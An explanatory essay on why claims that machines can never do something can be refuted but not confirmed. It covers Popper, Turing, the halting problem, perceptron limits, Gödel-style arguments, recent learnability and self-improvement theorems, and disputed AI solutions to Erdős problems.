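# Why impossibility claims about AI can be refuted but never confirmed

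## What a claim that machines cannot do something says, and which claims can be settled

An impossibility claim about artificial intelligence is a claim that no machine, or no machine of a stated kind, will ever do a stated thing. People have made such claims since the first computers, about abilities as different as writing a sonnet and having a sense of humour. One working machine is enough to refute such a claim, but the lack of one shows only that nobody has built it yet. This description fits the simplest impossibility claims well and others badly, depending largely on a claim's scope: which systems it covers, which task, with what resources and over what period.

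Alan Turing discussed these claims in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), under the heading "Arguments from Various Disabilities". He wrote that the typical critic grants that machines can do everything mentioned so far, but adds that "you will never be able to make one to do X". His examples of X included being kind, having initiative, telling right from wrong, making mistakes, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, and doing something really new. Critics usually gave no support for these claims, which Turing thought came from people's experience with machines. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime, all of them ugly, limited in purpose, useless for even a slightly different purpose, and with little variety of behaviour, and concludes, largely without noticing, that all machines must be like this. Turing called this "scientific induction",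 or reasoning from observed cases to a general rule, and thought the sample was far too small. He compared it to English children deciding that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

Turing also thought the sample was flawed because many of the limitations people had noticed in machines were associated with very small storage. He thought the complaint that machines lack diversity of behaviour was just a complaint about storage capacity. Until shortly before he wrote, a capacity of even a thousand digits was very rare. The computer then working at Manchester held about 165,000 binary digits, and he expected machines with about a billion in roughly fifty years.

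None of this shows that any particular X is possible. A conclusion reached by poor induction can still be true. If Turing's diagnosis is right, it removes a reason to believe impossibility claims but gives no reason to disbelieve them.

### Laws as denials of existence

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the standard account of how observation can test a general claim. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) pointed out that a law of nature amounts to a denial that something exists. The law of the conservation of energy, for example, becomes "There is no perpetual motion machine". He compared laws in this form to prohibitions. They are falsifiable because they rule something out, so someone can describe in advance an observation that would contradict them. Anyone who accepts a report of a perpetual motion machine in a particular place has to give up the law. "No machine will ever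 do X" has the same form, and a machine that does X would refute it.

Popper called such statements strictly universal. They name no particular thing, place or date, so they apply to all of space and time. The denial of a strictly universal statement is a strictly existential one, such as "There is a perpetual motion machine". A single example proves the existential statement true and the universal one false. No observation can prove the existential statement false or the universal one true, because nobody can search the whole world, past and future, to make sure that a thing is absent. Popper called both kinds of statement "unilaterally decidable".

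Popper added that the logic itself is symmetrical. The asymmetry arises because observation reports concern particular things at particular places and times. Such a report can contradict a universal statement or establish an existential one, but it can't establish a universal statement or contradict an existential one. The prediction that some machine will one day do X can therefore be confirmed but never refuted, the reverse of the critic's claim that no machine ever will. Popper classed isolated existential statements like this as "metaphysical", outside empirical science. An existential statement can become testable, however, as part of a larger theory. Chemists searched in vain for the element with atomic number 72, hafnium, until Niels Bohr predicted several of its properties from his theory of the atom, which made the claim that it existed testable. Similarly, "some machine will one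 day do X" rules out nothing on its own, but it becomes a prediction that can fail if someone specifies the kind of machine, how it will be built and by when.

### Five forms of claim

People arguing about AI conflate claims that differ in whether observation can confirm or refute them. In the table below, a demonstration is a checked case in which a system within the claim's scope does what the claim rules out or predicts.

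| Claim | Can observation verify it? | Can observation refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| No machine will ever do X | No | Yes, by one demonstration |
| Some machine will one day do X | Yes, by one demonstration | No |
| No machine will do X by the end of 2030 | Yes, once the date has passed | Yes, by one demonstration before then |
| This model cannot do X, however anyone prompts it | Not in practice | Yes, by one way of prompting that works reliably |
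| Out of an unlimited set of tasks, there is at least one that no machine will ever do | No | No |

A claim with a date, such as "No machine will do X by the end of 2030", covers a limited period, so it is no longer a strict statement in Popper's sense, and people can in principle search that period for a counterexample. If no machine has done X by the end of 2030, the claim is true and stays true whatever machines do later. Confirming it in practice requires knowing that no laboratory did X in private. The claim also has to concern what machines do, because a machine might exist in 2030 that could have done X although nobody asked it to. Turing left this second gap open in his own dated forecast. He believed that in about fifty years it would "be possible to programme" computers so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling machine from human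 after five minutes of questions. The figures are exact, but because the forecast concerns what will be possible, it could be true even if nobody had written the program by then.

The claim about a single model has nearly the same structure as a claim about all machines, with ways of prompting in the place of machines, although it looks much narrower. To verify it, somebody would have to try every prompt. Language models read text in units called tokens, and most accept only a limited number of them at a time, so the number of prompts is finite. A complete search is therefore conceivable, but it can't be done in practice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 different prompts of a hundred tokens each.

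Someone who concedes every task that anybody has named can still retreat to the claim in the last row, that machines will fail at something. No number of demonstrations can refute this claim, because an unlimited supply of tasks always remains, and failures cannot verify it, because machines may succeed next year at any task they have failed so far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* gives a parallel case, the hypothesis that all ravens are white apart from some finite number of exceptions. However many black ravens turn up, they may all be exceptions. If the claim about machines covered only a fixed list of twenty tasks, machines that did all twenty would refute it.

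### What "can" means for a machine

The meaning of a claim that a model cannot do X depends on what it means for a model to be able to do X. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) proposed that, roughly, a model can do X exactly when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried".

An evaluator first decides what counts as doing X by choosing test questions and a standard of success for each. The evaluator then fixes the background conditions, which include how to turn a question into a prompt, how to draw an answer from the model's output probabilities, and what surrounding software to attach. The model is able to do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across the questions when it tries. Harding and Sharadin use "trying" to mean that the best explanation of the model's output is that it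 is directed at X, without implying anything about intentions. They suggest testing for trying by changing the question. If the model is trying to add 23 and 34, changing 23 to 24 should change its answer, but replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not.

Each part of the definition prevents a particular misjudgement. The reliability requirement excludes answers that are right by luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every token at random, which has some chance of producing any correct answer but has hardly any abilities. The clause about trying excludes answers that are right by coincidence. A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question will give the right sum of 23 and 34 without adding anything. The phrase "some set of background conditions" separates having an ability from showing it on a given occasion, just as an expert who can tell Ming vases from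 forgeries keeps that skill in a badly lit room. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) applies the same caution to single test items, where a failure may come from ambiguous wording or from software that misreads the answer.

If "can" means that a model succeeds under some set of conditions, then "cannot" means that it fails under every set, which is a claim about every prompt, sampling method and tool. Harding and Sharadin's procedure has the evaluator test the model under "several" sets of conditions, and then conclude that the model lacks the ability if no set exists in which it succeeds. An evaluator who has tried ten sets without success has some reason to think that the model lacks the ability, but has not verified it, because an untested set might work.

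Reliability also comes in degrees. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts problems by the probability that a given model solves them within a fixed computing budget. Below a vanishingly small bound, success is a "statistical impossibility" for the model in its current state. Above a higher threshold, the model solves the problem dependably, and between the two it succeeds on some attempts and fails on others. Someone who says that a model cannot do X may mean that it never does X, or only that nobody could depend on it to do X. A success rate of one in twenty refutes the first claim but not the second. The appropriate threshold depends on the task. Harding and Sharadin remark that even a single instance of a model producing hate speech may be cause for concern. No finite run of successes strictly entails that a model is reliable, just as a million tails in a row are logically consistent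 with a coin that favours heads. A refutation in the table's reliability row therefore always rests on a statistical standard that people have agreed to accept, which the table does not show.

A claim that "this model cannot" do something also needs a clear definition of "this model". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates the system's identity conditions (architecture, parameters, version, whether developers have fine-tuned it) from its operational context (access route, settings, tools, computing budget). Harding and Sharadin likewise identify a language model by its architecture and parameters and treat most of the rest as conditions that an evaluator may vary. Under that convention, success with a new prompt refutes the claim. Success after further training does not, because training changes the parameters and so produces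 a different model, though it may still refute a claim about the whole family of models.

### Cannot yet and cannot ever

Most of the failures people observe are failures of existing machines, and Turing anticipated that these would be confused with the limits of all possible machines. He answered the suggestion that someone simply try his test on the computers of the day by saying that the question was whether there are "imaginable computers which would do well". A thorough survey can come close to settling a claim that machines cannot yet do X, because that claim covers a finite list of systems, whereas a claim that they can never do X also covers systems that nobody has designed.

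Ada Lovelace's famous remark about Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine shows how easily the narrower claim turns into the wider one. In 1842 she wrote that the Engine, a mechanical computer that Babbage planned but never completed, "has no pretensions to originate anything". Readers have often taken this as a verdict on computers in general. Douglas Hartree, whom Turing quotes with approval, read it more modestly in 1949. He left open whether anyone could build equipment that would "think for itself", and said only that the machines built or planned at the time did not seem able to. Turing went further. The Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed, and a suitable program, it could mimic any machine that works in discrete steps. If any such machine can originate something, then in a sense the Engine could too. Lovelace's evidence gave her no reason to believe that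 the Engine could originate anything, but it did not show that the Engine couldn't.

To show that machines will never do something they can't do yet, a critic needs a reason that also applies to machines nobody has built. Mathematical logic provides such a reason for certain tasks. Without one, the critic is extrapolating from existing machines, which is the induction Turing criticized.

### A rule for answering while the evidence comes in

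Suppose somebody has to give an answer now but may revise it later. Formal learning theory, a field shared by philosophers and computer scientists, studies which rules for revising answers lead to the truth. Each year brings a report, either 0 (no machine has done X) or 1 (a machine has done X), and the reports form an endless sequence. A rule assigns "impossible", "possible" or "no opinion yet" to every finite stretch of reports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Basic Formal Definitions* (2026) defines the following terms. A rule converges to an answer by time *n* if it gives that answer at *n* and at every later time. It is reliable if it converges to the correct answer on every sequence that the background assumptions allow. A change of mind occurs when the rule replaces a definite answer with something else; moving from "no opinion yet" to a definite answer does not count.

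One rule is to answer "impossible" until a demonstration appears and "possible" from then on. If the reports are 0 every year, forever, the answer is correct from the first year and never changes. If a 1 appears, the answer changes that year and is correct afterwards. The rule therefore reaches the correct answer after at most one change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy proves the same result for an ornithologist who asserts that all ravens are black until a raven of another colour turns up.

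Other rules do worse on the same problem. A strict sceptic who gives no answer until a demonstration appears never has to retract one, but will never answer if no demonstration comes. An optimist who answers "possible" before any demonstration must eventually switch to "impossible", or stay wrong forever if none comes. After the switch, a demonstration may arrive and force a second change.

The result assumes that anything possible is eventually demonstrated. In the ornithologist's case, the only non-black ravens might stay hidden forever, and "all ravens are black" would then fit every observation but still be false. The assumption is more doubtful for machines than for birds, since someone has to want a demonstration, pay for it and publish it. It is reasonable for a task that many well-funded groups are attempting, but not for one that would take more computing power than anyone will ever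 buy. Without the assumption, the rule still leads to the truth about whether a demonstration will ever appear, but it can end up permanently wrong about whether X is possible.

Not every question of this kind has a reliable rule. Some hypotheses that no observation could refute do have one. For example, an inquirer who knows that either all but finitely many ravens are white or all but finitely many are black can answer with whichever colour has a clear majority so far, and will end up right. But no rule is reliable for the claim that some task in an unlimited set will stay undone for ever, unless something known in advance excludes histories like the following. Whatever rule the inquirer follows, machines could work through a numbered list of the tasks in order until the inquirer answers that every task will eventually be done. They then stop until the inquirer answers that some task will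 stay undone, resume with the next task, and so on. If the inquirer refuses to switch at any stage, that stage continues for ever and the inquirer stays wrong. If the inquirer always switches, the answers never settle.

Even where the simple rule leads to the right answer, it gives the inquirer no signal that it has done so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this with a phrase from William James, "no bell tolls". If X is impossible, the inquirer has the right answer from the beginning, but the reports so far are the same as they would be if a machine were going to do X for the first time next year. The inquirer finds out that the question is closed only if a machine does X.

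The rule also doesn't indicate how probable a demonstration is. An old objection to theories of this type, which the encyclopedia credits to Wesley Salmon, is that convergence in the long run is compatible with any behaviour in the short run. Counting changes of mind partly answers the objection, because it rules out asserting "possible" when every attempt so far has failed. But the rule gives the answer "impossible" whether the failures have lasted one year or a hundred, and whether machines have come nowhere near the task or can almost do it. An inquirer could follow the rule and still bet heavily on a demonstration next year, because the rule is meant only to minimize retractions.

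### Verified and supported

Evidence supports a claim when it raises the odds that the claim is true without settling it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, the logical empiricists, a group of philosophers around the Vienna Circle, at first held that a statement has meaning only if someone could in principle verify it. By that standard "all swans are white" is meaningless, since nobody can check every swan, yet science is full of such statements. Partly for this reason, they gave up verification as the test of meaning and turned to confirmation by evidence.

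Popper rejected that step too. He held that evidence never gives grounds for believing a theory true, or even likely to be true. If a theory has passed its tests, that means only that observation has not yet refuted it. On this view, decades of failed attempts at X do not make it any more probable that X is impossible. This position is hard to maintain outside philosophy. If fifty capable teams had tried to build a machine and failed, most people would expect less of the fifty-first team than they had of the first.

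The slogan that impossibility claims can be refuted but never confirmed therefore has two readings. If "confirmed" means verified, the slogan is correct for claims about all machines at all times that rest on observation alone. If it means supported, the slogan holds only for someone who accepts Popper's stricter doctrine. Everyone else can calculate how much support a claim has from how hard people have tried and how soon they could have expected to succeed. Critics who think a long record of failure settles the question mistake support for verification, as do enthusiasts who dismiss the record because nobody has proved the thing impossible.

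## Mathematical proof, and how much of a claim it secures

A mathematical proof can verify that no machine will ever do X, without anyone having to examine future machines, by showing that a machine doing X would involve a contradiction. However, the proof applies only to machines, tasks and resources as its author has defined them. Extending it to the machines people build requires a further premise, that those machines and tasks fit the definitions. Most disagreement about the best-known proofs against AI has concerned this premise rather than the mathematics.

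### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. No program can do this. The usual proof, which derives from a result Turing published in 1937, has four steps.

1. Suppose that a program H solves the problem. Given the text of any program and any input, H prints "stops" or "runs for ever", and it is always right.
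2. Use H to write a second program, D. Given the text of a program P, D runs H to find out whether P stops when its input is its own text. If H prints "stops", D enters an endless loop. If H prints "runs for ever", D stops.
3. Run D on its own text. If H prints "stops", D loops. If H prints "runs for ever", D stops. Either way, H is wrong about D.
4. H was supposed to be always right, so there is no such program.

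The proof covers every program that anyone could write, in any language and for a computer of any speed. In his 1950 paper, Turing restated the result for machines that answer yes-or-no questions. Any such machine will answer some questions wrongly, or never answer them however long the interrogator waits. The proof therefore verifies the undated impossibility claim that no program will ever tell correctly, in every case, whether a program stops.

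The theorem rules out only a machine that can tell in every case whether a program will stop. It does not prevent a machine from recognizing that a program which adds two numbers and prints the sum will stop. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) makes the same point about finding proofs in mathematics. The argument that finding proofs is inherently hard concerns a decision problem with infinitely many instances, so it leaves open how well a machine will do on any particular conjecture. One of the paper's case studies is the Robbins problem, a question in algebra from the 1930s that a theorem-proving program called EQP settled in 1996.

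The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with a fixed store and no further input has a finite number of possible states, and once it returns to an earlier state it will repeat itself forever. Turing put the number of states of the Manchester computer at about 2^165,000. Anyone who watched it run for more steps than that would know it was never going to stop. This method always works in principle but is useless in practice, since the number of steps has about 50,000 digits. For a real computer, the obstacle is the amount of computation required, which the halting theorem by itself does not establish.

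The theorem concerns Turing machines, the mathematical model of a computer that Turing introduced in the same work. The model covers any program that runs on an ordinary computer. The claim that it also covers every physical device is a form of the Church–Turing thesis. This claim has strong support, because nobody has built a device that can compute more than a Turing machine can, but nobody has proved it.

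### Escaping a theorem by adding a layer

A theorem about a narrow class of machines may not apply to a slightly wider one. The perceptron, an early artificial neural network, shows how small the difference between the two classes can be. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved several limits on machines of this type. The most famous concerns "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. With weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and threshold *t*, a perceptron that computes XOR must meet four conditions.

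| Inputs | Required output | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ *t* |
| 1, 0 | 1 | *w*₁ > *t* |
| 0, 1 | 1 | *w*₂ > *t* |
| 1, 1 | 0 | *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t* |

Adding the second and third conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t*. The first condition requires that *t* is not negative, so 2*t* is at least *t*, and therefore *w*₁ + *w*₂ > *t*. This contradicts the fourth condition. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so more training data or a faster computer would not help.

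A network can compute XOR if it has a layer of two units between the inputs and the output. Unit A outputs 1 if the sum of the inputs exceeds 0.5, which happens when at least one input is 1. Unit B outputs 1 if the sum exceeds 1.5, which happens only when both inputs are 1. The final unit outputs 1 if A minus B exceeds 0.5. That difference is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 when the inputs are equal.

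Minsky and Papert's 1969 theorem covers only networks whose inputs feed straight into the output unit. They had no comparable theorem about networks with more layers, only an intuitive judgement that extending their study to them would prove sterile, which they left to later researchers to confirm or reject. Anyone who took the book as proof that neural networks were a dead end was relying on that judgement rather than the theorem. From the 1980s researchers trained networks with several layers on a wide range of tasks, which showed that the judgement was wrong, but the theorem still holds.

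### Arguments from the human mind

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent logical system powerful enough for arithmetic has statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. Several writers have argued from this that no machine can match the human mind. Turing discussed the idea under the heading "The Mathematical Objection", and the philosopher J. R. Lucas developed it at length in 1961. A machine that proves theorems of arithmetic corresponds to a logical system. Gödel's method produces a sentence G for that system which amounts to "the system cannot prove G". If the system is consistent, it can't prove G, so G is true. Lucas argued that a person can follow this reasoning and see that G is true, and so can do something the machine can't.

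The theorem is secure, but the argument also depends on the premise that people are free of the limitation. Turing replied that the objectors had stated this "without any sort of proof". He admitted that people feel superior when they catch a machine out, but noted that they often give wrong answers themselves. A person who catches a machine out has also outdone only that machine. Another machine may answer a question the first could not, and nobody can outdo all machines at once.

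Lucas's argument has a gap as well. The person has shown only that G is true if the system is consistent, and the system can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, the person has to know that the system is consistent, and nobody knows how to check this for a system complicated enough to match a human mind. The argument also assumes that human reasoning is consistent, and evidence from ordinary life suggests that it isn't.

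A rigorous proof does not support a claim about the world if its symbols do not match anything real. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) discusses Reinhardt's earlier attempt to turn a Gödel-style claim about minds into a theorem. The proof is rigorous, but applying it to the world requires reading one of its symbols as "provable by the human mind", an interpretation the paper considers fatally flawed. The paper offers its own theorem about agents that may make mistakes, so nobody has to assume that human reasoning is infallible.

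Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith also start from the human mind, but rely on the mathematics of complex systems. Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* argues against artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system with the full range of human intellectual abilities. Rapaport (2023) summarizes their argument in a review titled *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* They argue that the human brain is a complex system, and that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software. This would require a mathematical model that predicts what the brain will do. They hold that modeling a complex system in this way is mathematically impossible, and conclude that AGI is too.

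Landgrebe and Smith support the third step by arguing that averages over space and time lose essential information about a complex system, and that the system's behaviour depends on more than its last step or two. They conclude that no predictive model will fit the data and that language has no distribution from which anyone could sample adequate training material.

Rapaport objected that Landgrebe and Smith claim a mathematical impossibility without proving it mathematically. They write that complex systems do not meet the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model", but their conclusion needs the stronger premise that no other type is possible. Rapaport thought they might have overlooked alternatives, because they had done so in a much simpler case. They count three types of logic that a computer can handle, and he could at once name three more. AI researchers had studied one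 of these, relevance logic, for some forty years at the university where he and Smith both worked. He also pointed out that the specialists they cite on complex systems hold that such systems are algorithmic and that people can understand them.

Rapaport rejected the demand for emulation too. A program simulates a person if it produces the same behaviour by any means, and emulates the person if it also does so in the same way. Simulation is enough for most AI researchers, and since people differ in intelligence, a machine only has to come within the human range. Landgrebe and Smith write that self-driving cars need the sort of reliability that mathematical proof provides. Human drivers, who are complex systems coping imperfectly with other complex systems, don't have that reliability, and Rapaport saw no reason to require it of a machine.

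Landgrebe and Smith define complex systems as systems that resist reliable prediction, so their claim that such systems cannot be adequately modelled seems close to true by definition. Their argument then depends on intelligence requiring exact prediction of such a system, which they have not proved. As Rapaport put it, they show at most that AGI is impossible in practice with current mathematical techniques. Extending this conclusion to all future techniques is the same kind of induction that Turing criticized.

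### Arguments from how machines learn

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, do have a theorem. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. Dr. Ingenia has flawless examples of human behaviour, each pairing a situation with something that a person might do in it, and may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program, no longer than some fixed limit, that picks human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance. If |*B*ₛ| of the |*B*| possible behaviours are human-like in situation *s*, the program has to succeed with probability at least |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*). Here *n* is the length of the description of the situation, and the margin ε(*n*) may be very small, provided that it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed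 power of *n*. The method may also fail on most of its runs.

Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning, and their "Ingenia Theorem" is that it is intractable, meaning that the time any method needs soon becomes astronomical as situations become more complex. The proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, in which a solver receives samples of inputs paired with one-bit answers. The solver has to say whether some short, fast program predicts every answer correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and one of the two is guaranteed to be true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

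Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Somebody could run it several times on the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance and test the resulting programs on fresh samples. If the best program clearly beat a coin toss, the first case would hold, and if not, the second. This would quickly solve a problem that is supposed to have no fast solution, so Dr. Ingenia cannot have such a method. That conclusion depends on the assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast solution, which computer scientists believe but have not proved.

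Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from the theorem that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and that such systems are at best "decoys". They call the result a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because real engineers have worse data than Dr. Ingenia and must meet a higher standard.

Within months, Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objected that the proof changes where the samples come from. The task is described using samples of human behaviour, but the proof takes them from Perfect-vs-Chance, where they can follow any pattern that a fast program can generate. A learning method might work well on human behaviour and fail on some of those patterns. The proof establishes that no fast method can learn every such pattern, which is roughly what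 computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy showed that something must be wrong with the argument by replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs that researchers use to test image recognition. The mathematics stays the same and seems to prove that no machine can feasibly learn to classify the photographs, although a neural network had learned to do it well by 2012. A similar substitution would seem to prove that machines can't learn to tell dark pictures from light ones.

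The difference is structure that a learning method can exploit. Records of human chess games follow the rules of chess, and natural images also have regularities. Learning methods are known to fail on the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can recover it, but nobody has shown that ordinary human behaviour contains anything similar. Guerzhoy compared the mistake to calling one particular logic puzzle intractable because it belongs to a family that is hard in general, even though some puzzles in that family are easy.

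Guerzhoy's argument also undermines the lower bound. A method that has to learn every possible pattern faces a harder task than one that has to learn only human behaviour, even though Dr. Ingenia's conditions are easier than an engineer's in some ways. To repair the proof, somebody would have to define human behaviour mathematically and show that it is hard to learn even for methods whose built-in assumptions suit it.

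A defender might point out that people can carry out algorithms, including ones whose results are hard to learn from examples. Guerzhoy doubted that people can execute arbitrary algorithms in their heads. If they use pen and paper and the data include the intermediate steps, learning may become easier.

He added that he had not proved the opposite, and that human behaviour might still be intractable to learn. No one has proved the premise that links the theorem to AI, which is that learning human behaviour is as hard as learning the worst possible pattern.

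Zenil (2026), in *On Solomonoff Induction in Large Language Models and the Limits of Self-Improving*, states the linking condition openly. The subject is a model that produces training data for its own successor, which some people have seen as the beginning of runaway self-improvement. Call the distribution of real data *P*, the model at generation *t* *Q*ₜ, and the share of real data in the training mixture α. An ideal learner then follows the rule

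*Q*ₜ₊₁ = α*P* + (1 − α)*Q*ₜ.

With no real data, α is 0 and an ideal learner would copy its predecessor. A model that learns from a finite sample can also lose phrases its predecessor used. Suppose a model uses some phrase in one text out of 10,000, and its successor learns from 1,000 of its texts. The phrase has about a 90 per cent chance of appearing in none of them. If so, a successor that reproduces the frequencies in its sample will never use the phrase, and neither will any later generation. Zenil's theorem is that under these conditions the variety of the model's output, measured as entropy, falls on average from one generation to the next.

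A steady supply of real data reverses the result. If α is always 0.1, the weight of the original model falls by a tenth each generation, to about half a per cent after fifty, and an ideal learner converges on *P*. An earlier version of the paper said the outcome depended on whether the share of real data shrinks towards zero. The revised version says this was too strong, because shares that tend to zero can still have an unlimited sum. For example, if the share is 1/2 in the first generation, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, the weight of the original model after *t* generations is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on, which comes to 1/(*t* + 1). This weight also tends to zero, so an ideal learner still converges on *P*.

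Zenil writes that the results "do not prove that all forms of recursive self-improvement collapse". A chess program that learns by playing itself can use the rules to determine who won, and a model that writes code can run tests, so neither depends only on its own output. The linking premise, that a self-improving AI would lack any such check, is empirical, and it is false of these systems. The earlier version of the paper added that no perfect check exists for open-ended tasks such as reasoning in ordinary language, and that a check which is itself a learned model could degrade too. Both points may be true, but the theorem does not show that a check has to be perfect.

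People often leave out these conditions when they repeat the results. Web Directions' *The Problem with “Mathematically Proven” Claims About LLMs* describes a blog post that presented Zenil's paper under the title "AI Cannot Self Improve and Math behind PROVES IT!", although the paper called its result "conditional rather than universal". The essay finds that the conditions of two other theorems about large language models (LLMs) were dropped in the same way. In 2024 Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli proved that LLMs will inevitably hallucinate, or produce false answers. They counted any failure to reproduce the output of a computable function as hallucination, a definition under which a pocket calculator also hallucinates. They also exempted models that receive information about the right answers from outside their training examples. In a 2025 reply, Suzuki and colleagues accepted that hallucinations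 are inevitable in this sense but argued that developers can make them statistically negligible.

The other theorem, by Varin Sikka and Vishal Sikka, is that a model can't correctly carry out a task that needs more computing than the limited amount the model does for each token. The Sikkas acknowledge that several models working together can do more than one model can alone. Web Directions adds that a model can also write a program and run it, which moves the extra computing outside the model. As with XOR, the theorem still holds, but it doesn't apply to these systems.

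### Physical laws and human examples

Some impossibility claims follow from physics. No computer in London will ever respond to an unexpected event in Sydney within a hundredth of a second, because a signal travelling at the speed of light would need about four hundredths even on a straight line through the Earth. The deduction is mathematical, but its premise, that no signal travels faster than light, is a universal law of the kind Popper described, which observation can't verify. The claim about London is at least as probable as the physics it follows from, which has survived more than a century of severe testing, so it has very strong support, but it isn't verified in the way the halting theorem is. Few impossibility claims about AI have this kind of support, because no known physical law rules out a machine writing a good sonnet or telling right from wrong.

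If a person is a physical system, then any task a person does is one that some physical system can do. One human example therefore refutes the claim that the laws of nature rule the task out. It can also refute claims about resources. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so the laws of physics can't require a power station for what it does.

Some people reject the premise that a person is only a physical system. Turing considered the theological objection that thinking is a function of an immortal soul, and replied that this would restrict God's power to give a soul to something else. People who accept the premise still need another to get from "some physical system can do X" to "some machine can do X". Turing deliberately excluded "men born in the usual manner" from his definition of a machine and then limited the discussion to digital computers, so a claim about machines in his sense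 doesn't cover a human who does X. Rapaport reports that Landgrebe and Smith deny that the brain is a machine of any kind, while the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini counts it as one under a broader notion of computation. To conclude that a computer could do X, one has to assume that a program could reproduce whatever in the brain makes X possible, which many researchers find plausible but nobody has proved.

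van Rooij and colleagues accept that assumption for the sake of argument and still deny that engineers will succeed. Their theorem grants Dr. Ingenia that a suitable program exists and concerns only the time needed to find it by learning from examples. Pointing to a human being is no answer to this, because a human shows that the thing can exist, not that anyone can find it by a given method in a reasonable time. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are also possible in principle. Their argument fails, if Guerzhoy is right, because of the distributions in the proof.

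## When a demonstration counts as a refutation

One machine that does X refutes the claim that no machine can do X, but people often disagree about whether a machine has done X, because accepting a demonstration means accepting several other statements too. The French physicist Pierre Duhem described this general difficulty, which philosophers call the Duhem problem, in 1906. Testing a hypothesis in physics also means assuming that the instruments work and that the theories used to interpret their readings are correct. If the result contradicts the prediction, either the hypothesis or one of these assumptions is false, but the experiment doesn't show which.

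Suppose a critic claims that no language model will ever prove a theorem that mathematicians have been unable to prove, and a company then publishes what it says is such a proof. The critic has to give up the claim only after accepting that the proof is correct, that nobody had proved the theorem before, and that a language model found the proof without a mathematician supplying the main idea. The claim and these three statements can't all be true, but logic alone doesn't determine which of them is false. Duhem thought that scientists have to rely on good sense to decide. In disputes about machines, people can usually rely on more than good sense, because they can investigate each statement separately.

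### Ten Erdős problems that were not open

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved Erdős problems", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found published solutions that he hadn't known about. "Open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution, The Decoder explains. Weil deleted the post, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports.

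GPT-5's searches were still useful. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke wrote that mathematicians had wasted effort on problems that turned out to have known solutions. The searches would count against a claim that no language model can find obscure papers, but not against the claim that none can solve an open problem.

The confusion is easy to repeat. Between January 2024 and August 2025 the site changed 111 problems from "open" to "solved", though mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several Erdős problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that some of the problems in that wave already had solutions, and that number 397 was a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical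 Olympiad. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project that used AI to screen 700 problems labelled open, with human experts checking the results. It addressed 13 of them, with five solutions that seemed new and eight that were already in the literature.

Nobody can verify that a solution is new, because that would mean confirming that no earlier published solution exists. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes what it calls the first recognized case of an AI system solving an Erdős problem on its own. A volunteer who had often found earlier solutions to problems AI had reportedly solved searched the literature and found none for this one. The paper includes the caveat that one might still exist. A refutation that depends on novelty is therefore only as secure as the search for earlier work. But many impossibility claims don't depend on novelty. If the claim is only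 that no machine will ever prove a certain theorem, an earlier human proof matters only if the machine copied it.

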